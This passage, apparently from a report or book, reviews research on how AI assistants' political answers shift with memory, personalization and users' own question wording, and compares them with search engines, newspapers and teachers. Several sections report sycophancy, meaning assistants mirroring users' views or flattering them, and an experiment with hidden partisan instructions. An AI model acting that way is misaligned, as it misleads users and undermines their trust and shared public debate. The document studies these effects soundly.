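In most of the experiments on conversation, the model had little information about people beyond what they typed in one session. But an assistant that a tenant has used for a year may have a record of her job, her rent and her complaints about her landlord when she asks whether rent control works.

### What an assistant can know about a user

Some of this information comes from the conversation itself. With each new message, the model receives the whole exchange so far as input. If the tenant complains about her landlord in her first message and asks about rent control in her fifth, the model predicts its answer from text that includes the complaint.

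Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT at first kept only "saved memories", notes that it wrote when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that since April 2025 it has also drawn on past conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. A remark about a landlord could likewise affect a later answer on housing policy.

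The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes how users can turn off either kind of memory and correct what ChatGPT has recorded through a summary page. Deleting a fact completely takes more work, because it may remain in a saved memory, an old chat, a file or a connected app.

Some of these records are intimate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memories, gives the example of an entry about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Older platforms had to infer people's interests from likes, shares and clicks, whereas people tell an assistant about themselves in their own words.

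An assistant can also infer a user's politics from their opinions on particular issues. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They then started new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often when answering the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often when answering the Democratic one. With so few questions and accounts, some of the difference may be due to chance.

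What ChatGPT would remember was hard to predict. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated the personas' statements up to ten times, and ChatGPT stored nothing. After a longer discussion of abortion, it saved a detailed summary of the user's views, and it then saved a one-sentence opinion on diversity programmes as soon as the user stated it. On the Republican account, it saved nothing from 11 messages supporting gun rights.

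Knowing more about a user can make an answer more relevant. A tenant may want to know how a rent cap would affect her rent, and a landlord how it would affect his income, so two different answers can both be accurate. But assistants also tend to agree with people. Timoneda attributes this to post-training, in which people rank answers and tend to prefer agreeable ones.

### How far the older sources adapt

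An editor may write with local readers in mind, but everyone who opens the story gets the same text. A teacher can adapt much more, since she knows which students are struggling and perhaps whose family rents. But she says most things to the whole class. If she tells a landlord's son that rent control is foolish and a tenant's daughter that it is fair, the two can easily find out that she gave them different answers.

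Search engines personalize too, and in 2011 the internet activist Eli Pariser popularized the worry that this would enclose people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable information. Audits have mostly found less personalization than he feared. *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024) cites an early audit that attributed differences in 11.7 per cent of Google's results to personalization, and a study in which searchers with different ideologies worded their queries differently but still got similar results.

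In *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) recruited 187 Americans after Donald Trump's first inauguration to isolate the effect of a user's own data on search results. A browser extension ran each search simultaneously in a normal window and in an incognito window, which does not use the person's cookies. People who had logged in to a Google account got more personalized results. But in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) found little evidence of a filter bubble among 187 participants, also recruited after the inauguration.

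German results were similar. Before the 2017 federal election, more than 1,500 volunteers let a browser plug-in search Google for the names of parties and leading politicians several times a day. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018), in *What did you see?*, report that two volunteers who searched for the same politician at the same time had 7 to 8 of about 9 links in common. For party searches, 2 to 4 links differed. Many of the sites belonged to parties' local branches, so location probably explains much of the differences.

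To separate the effects of location and politics, Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022) created 150 automated users in 25 US cities for *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*. For over three months, some visited liberal websites, some visited conservative ones, and the rest visited neither. Google favoured local news sites and sites the user had visited before. A user's own politics made no clear difference to the political lean of the results, but users in Democratic cities saw more liberal results than users in Republican ones. Matter and colleagues compare this to the days when people read a familiar local newspaper.

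In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) ran searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict from Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York, and found more tailoring than earlier audits had. Results varied with location, as newspapers in those places would, but also with browsing history, even on Google and DuckDuckGo, which claim to limit its effect.

Users' own choices seem to matter more than Google's ranking. Northeastern University describes a study of the 2018 and 2020 US elections in which political leaning had a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how many partisan and unreliable news sources people saw on Google, but a more consistent one with the results they chose to follow.

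### What memory changed before the 2026 midterms

Most audits of assistants put questions to a model that has no information about the person asking. Princeton CITP instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and tested their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November 2026. A browser extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were needed because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news.

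Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without information about which answers had used memory. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on that scale. Answers with memory were at least a point closer to the user's party 19 per cent of the time and at least a point further away 14 per cent of the time.

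Memory affected ChatGPT's answers more when the question left it room to choose which facts to include. When people asked about local news, such as what had happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron, answers with and without memory differed by a point or more 38 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for two answers with the same memory setting.

Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice openly recommended a candidate, and both had used memory. Princeton CITP found no substantial change in the political lean of the sources or in the tone towards each candidate, and suggests that the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. The order in which answers named the candidates provides some evidence for this that does not depend on AI judges. Memory cut the share of answers that named the Republican first from 56 to 48 per cent for Democratic users, while the change for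 Republican users was small and unclear.

Princeton CITP warns that these results are preliminary and may change. The shift for Republicans was not statistically clear on its own (0.08 SD, against 0.11 SD for Democrats). The audit measured the answers, not their effect on readers, so a 0.10 SD shift in the answers does not mean that readers' opinions moved by that much. The audit may also understate total personalization, because the model often has access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off.

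### Whom assistants answer, refuse and mirror

People can also reveal their politics within a conversation, and Timoneda tested how AI assistants respond when they do. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, a user described a view on one topic over several messages, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for an answer. Scripts on the same topic differed only in the user's views, which on abortion ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

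Two AI judges assessed each answer. They counted it as a refusal if the system declined to give its own view, even if it explained both sides at length. They scored the remaining abortion answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The table gives the abortion results.

| System | Refusals | Range of average positions across user groups | Whom it answered more often |
|---|---|---|---|
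| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Liberals, slightly |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers outside one group | Strong conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | No steady trend |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Liberals |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Liberals |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | Nobody |

GPT-5.5 took a position with nearly everyone and adjusted it to the user, although it agreed with strong liberals and only offered strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek usually refused, but when it answered, its position varied across almost the whole scale. Only the GPT-5.5 figures are really secure, because the others depend on the minority of questions that Claude and DeepSeek answered.

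Refusing a direct question did not always keep the system's lean out of the conversation. DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three-quarters of the direct questions, but they had already replied to the user's opinions by then. DeepSeek's replies to the last of those opinions averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

The amount of mirroring varied greatly by topic. All six systems mirrored users' views on pineapple as a pizza topping, so they were clearly able to do it. All of them condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems gave essentially the same answer to everyone, and Gemma declined to take a position in about half its answers to sceptics. Grok's answers scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Developers can evidently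 train an assistant to give everyone the same answer on some subjects.

Timoneda's results look much more dramatic than Princeton's, but they come from a less ordinary situation, since few people explain their views over several messages and then demand an opinion three times. Timoneda also tested models outside their consumer products and asked about policies, and assistants may be more willing to take sides on policies than on candidates. The comparison still suggests that what a user says in the current conversation can matter much more than what the assistant remembers from earlier ones.

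### How Grok changed between releases

Timoneda had saved the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026, five months before the tests of Grok 4.3. Grok 3 mostly refused to answer until the user had pressed twice, and then answered liberals more often than conservatives. Its answers matched the user's side, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives.

Grok 4.3 answered sooner and was more willing to answer conservatives. It still leaned towards their view, averaging 0.83 with strong conservatives, but strong liberals now got answers between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals count as 5, the average across all users fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an audit that recorded only this average would have missed most of the change.

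The newer pattern fits the stated politics of Grok's developer, xAI, whose leaders presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too progressive. But nobody outside the company can tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training. The February conversations were also not part of the preregistered study, and a single AI judge scored this comparison.

### Mirroring and a common slant

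An assistant that leans to the right with everybody pushes all its users in the direction its developer set. If it instead mirrors each user's views, the users set the direction, and pushes to the left and right largely cancel out across the public. More mirroring may therefore drive people further apart while giving the developer less influence over average opinion.

A little algebra separates the two effects. Let d be the slant that all users get, with positive numbers meaning a lean to the right, and let m be the amount of mirroring. Republicans then get answers with a slant of d + m and Democrats get d − m. If the two groups are equally large, the average slant is d and the gap between them is 2m. Switching on memory in the Princeton audit changed the answers by +0.08 SD for Republicans and −0.11 SD for Democrats:

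d = (0.08 − 0.11) / 2 = −0.015

m = (0.08 + 0.11) / 2 = 0.095

Memory barely changed the average answer, but it moved the two parties' answers 0.19 SD apart. These figures exclude any slant that ChatGPT has with memory off, which would affect both parties alike.

A model can also mirror its users and lean to one side at the same time. GPT-5.5's average position on abortion ranged from 4.82 to 8.40 depending on the user, with a midpoint of 6.61, which is on the liberal side of the scale.

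The slants cancel only if the assistant mirrors everyone, and the developer's training largely determines whether it does. Suppose it shifts its answers to the right by m for Republicans and gives Democrats a neutral answer. The average slant is then m / 2 to the right, the same as if it had leaned right by m / 2 with everyone. Grok 4.3's treatment of abortion looked rather like this. Refusals can have the same effect, because a system that argues with one group and declines to discuss the subject with another influences only the first. So mirroring can make influence less concentrated, but one company still controls the policy on who gets mirrored.

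### Tailored persuasion

Personalization would be more worrying if someone used it to move everybody toward the same view. A campaign against rent control could warn a tenant that the policy will make her next flat harder to find and a landlord that it will reduce his income. Each would hear a different argument for the same position, so the influence would be concentrated as well as personal. A record of each person's fears would help the campaign choose its arguments.

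There is little evidence so far that such tailoring makes an assistant much more persuasive. In the "Levers" experiments, personalization added only 0.4 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect. That estimate may be too low for future assistants, which could have much more information about a user, such as a year of conversations. But the shifts that Princeton CITP found were towards users' existing politics, which would not help to convert opponents.

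Agreeable answers might instead harden the views people already hold, which is the filter-bubble worry again. Krafft and colleagues list four conditions for such a bubble to be dangerous: the source personalizes heavily, different groups receive largely different information, the content is politically charged, and people seldom use other sources. Assistants do discuss charged subjects, but ChatGPT's memory had a small effect, and very few people rely on AI as their main source of news. Luettgau and colleagues also found that an agreeable version of GPT-4o changed beliefs no more than the default version.

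The exception may be people who discuss politics with an assistant at length and make their views plain. They are the users whose views an assistant is most likely to mirror strongly, and a trial with one or two conversations is a poor test of how months of agreement would affect them.

### No common text

Even if personalization persuades few people, it makes an assistant's answers harder to discuss in public. When a newspaper publishes a slanted story on rent control, a landlord and a tenant can argue over the same paragraph, and a rival paper can quote it and reply. Parents can read the textbook their child is taught from. Two people who search Google may get different links, but each can read the pages the other found.

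This common ground has always had gaps, since readers of different newspapers often knew different facts. But anyone could buy and read the other side's paper. Only the user sees an assistant's answer unless she shares it, and she has no obvious reason to suspect that her neighbour got a different one. Timoneda points out that this kind of unequal treatment shows up only when conversations are compared, so a user can read every answer carefully and still miss it.

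If a tenant and a landlord compare screenshots and find that their answers disagree, they can't tell whether the assistant was responding to their politics or would have varied anyway. In the Princeton audit, nearly a quarter of paired local-news answers differed by a point or more in slant even when the same person asked with the same settings. Separating the two causes requires asking repeatedly from many accounts, which is a job for outside auditors.

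The record can also disappear. A library can keep the newspapers a town read in February 2026, but researchers can no longer question Grok 3. Timoneda could compare it with its successor only because the old conversations had been saved.

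## Whether asking the questions protects the user

People usually ask an assistant about politics because they want to know something, whereas students and newspaper readers often learn about an issue because a teacher or editor chose it. Asking the questions gives users some control, which could limit an assistant's influence even when its answers are slanted.

### The case for protection

A student can't skip the two weeks her course spends on price ceilings, and the exam gives her a reason to learn the official account. The Chinese students who got new textbooks had no say either. Newspaper readers are freer, but an editor still decides that the front page will be about rents rather than wages.

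A tenant using an AI assistant chooses what to ask and when. She can ask how a rent cap would affect her own flat instead of whether rent control works in general. If the answer seems one-sided, she can object, ask for the other side or close the app. An AI developer who wanted to turn the public against rent control would have to wait for people to bring it up, and few conversations touch on politics. Users also ask very different questions, so no single answer reaches everyone the way a textbook does.

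Most of this is true, but it protects the tenant from slant only if choosing the question also gives her some control over the answer.

### Control over the answer

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people on how search terms affect beliefs. In one, 674 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote their own search term. Whatever term they wrote, the researchers' search engine returned Google's top ten results for either the health benefits or the health risks of that food or drink.

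People shown their food's benefits rated its health effects 4.30 on average, compared with 3.62 among people shown its risks. The two groups found the results about equally useful and relevant. They had chosen the topic and worded the question themselves, but the selection of facts still influenced what they believed.

In another of the studies, 793 people wrote a question for a chatbot about how age affects mental abilities. ChatGPT answered each question in about 250 words. The researchers instructed one version to give the most relevant and accurate answer and the other to cover pros, cons and several perspectives. Users of the broader version ended up with a more positive view of ageing (3.98 against 3.40), probably because many of the questions were about decline. Neither instruction favoured a side, so a developer could shift average opinion by choosing how broad answers should be,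 even though that choice looks politically neutral.

The choice of assistant matters too. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how seven models answered everyday political questions and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave substantially more neutral answers than the other five. It also points out that a model can be liberal on average but conservative on climate change, so its general reputation may not help a user predict how a particular answer will lean.

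Retrieval adds another choice that the user doesn't make. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, describes an experiment from the last week of Japan's February 2026 general election, in which researchers asked AI models which party to support. The answers depended on which sources the models could access.

### Asking about what one knows least

People have little reason to ask about things they already understand. Users of Claude most often wanted help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, which get little news coverage. Slanted search rankings had much less effect on people who knew the candidates. Users may therefore be asking for help where they are easiest to influence.

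According to PsyPost, the University of Washington researchers who gave models hidden partisan instructions chose obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife law), because few people would have strong views on them. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), the paper on the experiment, reports that participants moved towards the model's bias whichever party they supported, both in their opinions and in how they divided up a budget.

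Hewitt and colleagues provide a weaker hint from ordinary assistants. After people talked with one, their answers differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on US political issues and 1.30 on policy for generative AI, which most people have probably thought about less. These averages count changes in either direction, including the random ones that occur when people answer the same question twice. Familiarity also doesn't always matter. In the experiment on AI summaries, it reduced how much summaries of benefits changed attitudes, but not how much summaries of harms did.

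### How people's own wording narrows the results

A landlord might ask "Why does rent control fail?" and a tenant "How does rent control protect people?" Each question is likely to bring up support for what the person already thinks. Wording the question herself, which seemed to protect the user, could therefore make it harder for her to find out she is wrong.

Between the 2020 US election and Joe Biden's inauguration, people in states with a larger Republican vote share tended more to search Google for "Trump won" or "Trump win" rather than the Biden equivalents (a correlation of 0.53 across the 50 states and Washington, DC). Leung and Urminsky tested the same pattern experimentally by asking 768 people what they believed about six topics and what search term they would use to learn more. Those who expected gas prices to rise, for example, tended to write searches about rising prices.

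In separate experiments, they randomly gave people one of two opposite phrases to search for, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", then compared the two groups' beliefs. They later repeated this with answers from ChatGPT. The table covers five of the topics.

| Topic | Searches that leaned one way | Correlation with earlier belief | Gap in beliefs after opposite Google searches (SD) | Gap after opposite ChatGPT questions (SD) |
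|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic effects of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |

The search results themselves caused the gaps in belief. People shown identical, balanced results about caffeine under different search terms did not differ in their beliefs. ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the other side, which may explain why the gap on nuclear energy was much smaller than with Google, but a gap remained on every topic.

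These gaps overstate what happens in ordinary use, because most people don't write one-sided searches. In another study, people searched for caffeine's health effects in their own words. The direction of the search term accounted for only about 7 per cent of the link between their beliefs before and after searching (0.045 out of 0.64). People mostly kept their opinions. But giving everyone the broad search term "caffeine health benefits and risks" weakened the link from 0.64 to 0.55.

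Across the studies that asked, only 5 to 11 per cent of people said they had chosen their search terms to confirm what they believed, and the results held without them. Searching a second time did not help much either, since people's final beliefs were no less tied to their original ones. When the researchers asked people beforehand to consider how the opposite search term might have affected them, the gap between the caffeine groups fell from 1.67 to 0.87 points.

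Leung and Urminsky caution that broader results may have less effect on polarized subjects, where people resist evidence that challenges them. Most of their topics were less polarized than abortion or immigration, though perhaps not much less than rent control.

This narrowing affects public opinion much as mirroring does, since users set the direction. The developer has more influence over how far an assistant corrects for one-sided wording. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did not make such changes consistently, and the caffeine result also appeared with Bing.

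### Questions in a chat window

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early test of whether people ask more one-sided questions in a chat than in a search box. In the study, 115 Americans researched universal health care, student debt relief or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. One group used a web search engine, another used a chatbot based on GPT-4 that linked to its sources, and a third used the same chatbot without links. Each person had to make at least three queries. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents per topic.

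The researchers counted the queries that favoured the person's existing view and subtracted those that favoured the opposite view. This surplus was 1.5 per cent of queries with web search and 15 to 16 per cent with the chatbots. Chat users wrote longer and more opinionated queries, perhaps because typing to a chatbot feels more like talking to a person. But they made only about 3.5 queries each, so the surplus was roughly half a query per person.

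Chat users' attitudes did not become more extreme, and the essays they wrote afterwards were no more one-sided than those of searchers. But they preferred an article that agreed with them over one that disagreed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for searchers. Measuring queries alone also makes web searchers look more even-handed than they were, because they selected information again when they clicked, opening an average of 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other.

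In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 more people a chatbot biased either towards or against their views. With an agreeable chatbot, the surplus of one-sided queries rose to 43 per cent and people's existing attitudes strengthened slightly, though the change in attitudes was borderline. A chatbot that disagreed barely changed what people asked (12 per cent), but their essays were somewhat more balanced.

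*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) studied the same problem among people looking for live events. It found that chat users covered fewer of three broad categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre) and asked more often for events that the catalogue did not contain. The paper attributes this to people asking for what they expect to find, which can happen without any political motive. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) suggests that people may unknowingly narrow their information through their prompts.

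There is less evidence that chat polarizes people. In the trials by Luettgau and colleagues, participants who researched with a chatbot switched sides on an issue about as often as those who used a search engine. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that AI advice had a stronger depolarizing effect on people who used AI more often outside the experiment.

### The experiment on ranked-choice voting

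*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered experiment released in August before peer review, tested whether a chatbot's sources and manner change people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting. Under this system, people rank the candidates by preference instead of choosing one. Many voters know little about it, so it resembles the local measures people ask an assistant for help with.

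The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that drew on either favourable or critical information and wrote in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. A test page at Syracuse University appears to come from this experiment. On it, users ask a "Policy Assistant AI" their own questions over three to five exchanges. The suggested questions are fairly neutral, such as how the system works and which cities use it. The chatbot answers from a collection of sources either for or against the policy, and the sycophantic versions add flattery.

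Slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller but significant effect of its own. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both. Trust in AI also weakened the effect of slanted information, while a general belief that machines are objective or accurate strengthened it.

This experiment comes close to directly testing the protective argument, because a user could word her question as fairly as she liked and still get her facts from a one-sided collection. However, the slant was probably stronger than an ordinary assistant's, and participants did not choose the topic.

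Luettgau and colleagues found that GPT-4o had no greater effect when it was told to persuade or to agree, which seems to contradict this result. But their study covered prominent issues such as immigration and climate change, on which people had probably already formed opinions. They also mainly measured how accurate people's beliefs were. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so it might have moved some people towards true statements and others away from them, leaving the average unchanged.

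### Objecting and leaving

When a model is arguing for one side, it can use a person's objection to choose which evidence to offer next. In the experiments before the 2024 US election, the models were even more effective with people who initially opposed the candidate being promoted than with those who already agreed, according to Scimex. Opponents have more room to move on the scale, which may explain part of the difference, but their disagreement clearly didn't protect them.

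Firm opinions may offer more protection. Wise and colleagues read their participants' conversations about defence spending and found that moderates seemed the easiest to convince, while people with more extreme views could become entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This finding, which they treat as exploratory, suggests that objecting best protects people who were unlikely to change their minds anyway.

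An ordinary assistant may respond to an objection by agreeing with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that such agreement, even without falsehoods, distorts a person's picture of the world by selecting responses that reinforce what she believes. A tenant who objects to an answer and gets a concession still doesn't know whether her objection was good.

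A user can always leave an assistant, but a newspaper reader can leave too, so this freedom is an advantage only over school. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people tended to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. Yet agreement made their attitudes more extreme, and disagreement made them less extreme. Users who quit whenever an assistant seems biased could therefore end up with the one that reinforces their views. But the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did not prefer a more sycophantic AI, and they were not drawn to AI advice in the tasks where it was more polarizing.

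### The comparison with search

Search engines also respond only when the user asks. People in the ranking experiments typed their own queries or chose which pages to open, and could stop when they liked. Slanted rankings still changed their preferences. The fact that users ask the questions therefore distinguishes assistants from editors and teachers, but not from search engines.

Asking may still weaken a slanted source's influence without removing it. Testing this would require giving the same content to people who had asked for it and people who had not. The "Levers" comparison of conversations with written messages comes closest, but the conversations also contained much more evidence. In most of the experiments on search and assistants, the researchers also chose the topic, and people with a real decision to make might read more critically than paid participants.

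### Political content nobody asked for

Users also come across political content without asking for it. Someone who looks up how rent control works has chosen the subject, but Google may put an AI summary she didn't ask for above the links. Even if she wanted to compare several pages, she may read the summary's conclusion first.

Help with writing can influence people less obviously. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about a topic with an assistant that favoured one side. Their texts leaned further towards that side, and their own opinions then shifted the same way. Jakesch's group calls this "latent persuasion". The writers had asked for help with sentences, so they may have had no reason to examine the assistant's opinions.

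A tenant who wants help with a letter to the housing department could be in a similar position. The assistant might suggest "fair rents" or "price controls", or add a sentence on why the law exists, and she might accept the wording because it suits the letter. Answers about budgeting, moving house or a school essay can also contain political framing. These users have not chosen the political topic, so the argument that asking the questions protects them does not apply.

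### What is left of the agenda

Editors can make a whole country think about rents this week, and their choice of stories also influences what people ask assistants. An assistant that waits for questions can't easily do the same. It can suggest a follow-up question, but the user is free to ignore it. The fact that users ask the questions therefore limits a developer's power to set the agenda.

Asking the questions lets users choose the subject, but it does much less to limit framing or the choice of facts. When a rent control measure is in the news, thousands of tenants and landlords may ask the same model their own questions about it within a few days. The developer did not raise the subject, but its training and retrieval settings still help determine which studies these users hear about and how the answers frame them.

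## Trust in assistants and their human-like manner

A tenant may tell a pollster that she doesn't trust chatbots, then accept what one tells her about rent control that evening and thank it. Surveys measure only stated trust, but experiments can also measure reliance, which means changing an answer or a decision to match the advice. People can also treat an assistant as a person, for example by confiding in it or missing it, without relying on it for facts.

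### What people say they trust

According to the Reuters Institute, 20 per cent of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37 per cent trust most news most of the time. Trust is higher among people who use chatbots for news (44 per cent) than among those who don't (17 per cent).

Users may trust chatbots more because they have learned from experience that the answers are good, but people who already trusted chatbots were probably also more likely to start using them. About 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news, so the figures imply that roughly 22 per cent of those who trust chatbots are users, compared with 7 per cent of those who don't. Users could therefore trust chatbots more than non-users do even if using one never changed anyone's trust. People also use chatbots more in countries where trust in them is higher, and this link is much stronger than for social media, where people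 often come across news without looking for it.

The users' 44 per cent is not directly comparable with the public's 37 per cent, because chatbot users are unusually interested in news and may also trust other news more than average. The institute's chapter on chatbots has no matching figures for search engines or teachers. A general rating of teachers would be a poor substitute, because it would combine opinions of how well they teach with opinions of what they say about politics.

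How much people say they trust AI also doesn't reliably predict whether it will change their minds. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, summaries of harms had more effect on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI more. But in the experiment on ranked-choice voting, slanted information had less effect on people who trusted AI more. Neither experiment assigned trust at random, so other differences between trusting and distrusting people may explain these results. Specific doubts may also do little to lower general trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger of two warnings about bias lowered general trust in chatbots by only 0.10 SD.

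### Relying on an adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people rely on an AI adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with one right and one wrong answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much this record affected participants' reliance on the adviser.

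In one of the experiments, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which the participant had answered correctly with about 95 per cent confidence. Among participants who had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, advisers that had always been right before persuaded 67 per cent to switch to the wrong answer, while advisers that had always been wrong persuaded 21 per cent. Among participants who had not seen the correct answers, the accurate advisers persuaded 38 per cent and the inaccurate ones 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

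Participants distinguished between advisers somewhat better in their ratings than in their behaviour. In another experiment without feedback, they noticed that the accurate adviser had made fewer mistakes than the inaccurate one. But on a final question about which they were unsure, they followed both about equally often (90 and 89 per cent). Reliance was high from the first conversation and fell mostly when participants found out that an adviser had been wrong.

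Policy questions rarely provide that kind of feedback. A tenant can tell at once whether an assistant has fixed her spreadsheet, but if she asks whether a rent cap will reduce building in her city, she may wait ten years for the evidence, and economists may then disagree about the cause. The 67 per cent figure suggests that a good record can make a later error more persuasive. Jones and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning question throughout, so it is unclear whether trust earned on spreadsheets carries over to politics.

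### What teachers and editors can lose

A teacher's authority comes partly from her school, which lets her grade the exam. A student may therefore learn the official account of rent control without believing it. Her authority also comes from the months she has spent with the class, who have seen whether she admits mistakes. If she misleads her students, a parent can complain to the head teacher, who knows whom to question.

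Most readers never meet the editor of their newspaper, so they rely on the paper's reputation. A paper that prints a false story about a landlord may have to publish a correction or pay damages, and its rivals have a reason to publicise the mistake. The paper's reputation therefore depends largely on how well it has done the kind of work readers trust it to do.

Much of an assistant's reputation may come from its help with coding, letters and recipes rather than from its answers on policy. No individual signs its answer to a question about rent control, for example, and rivals can't correct an answer that only one user has seen. A developer can lose users after a public scandal, but a slight slant in millions of private answers is much less likely to cause a scandal.

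A record of accuracy seems to help an AI adviser more than a human stranger. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, where all participants got feedback, people followed AI advisers 90 per cent of the time when the advisers had a perfect record and 55 per cent when they had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, too close to distinguish. But the human advisers were other participants typing short messages to people they had just met, so the result may not apply to a teacher, who has a year to build a reputation with her class.

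### Whether a machine seems impartial

People may be more willing to accept an assistant's answer because they assume that machines are objective, an assumption psychologists call the "machine heuristic". A landlord and a tenants' organiser both have something to gain from a vote on rents, while a computer program appears to have no stake in it. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they were attributed to AI. People may also find it less embarrassing to concede a point to a machine than to a person.

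If this explanation is right, the same words should be more persuasive when people think they come from an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or no one. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100.

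Other researchers have varied what people were told about their conversation partner. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. It introduced itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue against participants' own unfounded beliefs, and described it as either an AI or an "expert". Ballot's group ran a similar study on Covid-19 conspiracy theories, but instead of using the word "expert", they explicitly described the partner as human.

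| Study | Subject | Result with an AI label, compared with a human or "expert" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Four little-discussed policies | 1.0 point less persuasive out of 100, within the range of chance |
| Chen and colleagues | College fees for undocumented immigrants | No clear difference at once or after five weeks |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | No clear difference |
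| Ballot and colleagues | Covid-19 conspiracy theories | 5.9 points less persuasive out of 100 |

None of the four experiments found the persuasive advantage for AI that the impartial-machine explanation predicts, and Ballot and colleagues found the reverse. People's confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points when they thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a human. They also rated the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially on personal matters such as health.

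That result has a weakness, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The excluded people were similar to the rest in age, education and earlier belief, but they may have been more suspicious by nature, and equally suspicious people stayed in the AI group. Boissin and colleagues had a related problem. Only 45 per cent of those told about an "expert" clearly described a human, though the result held when people who had detected the AI were left out.

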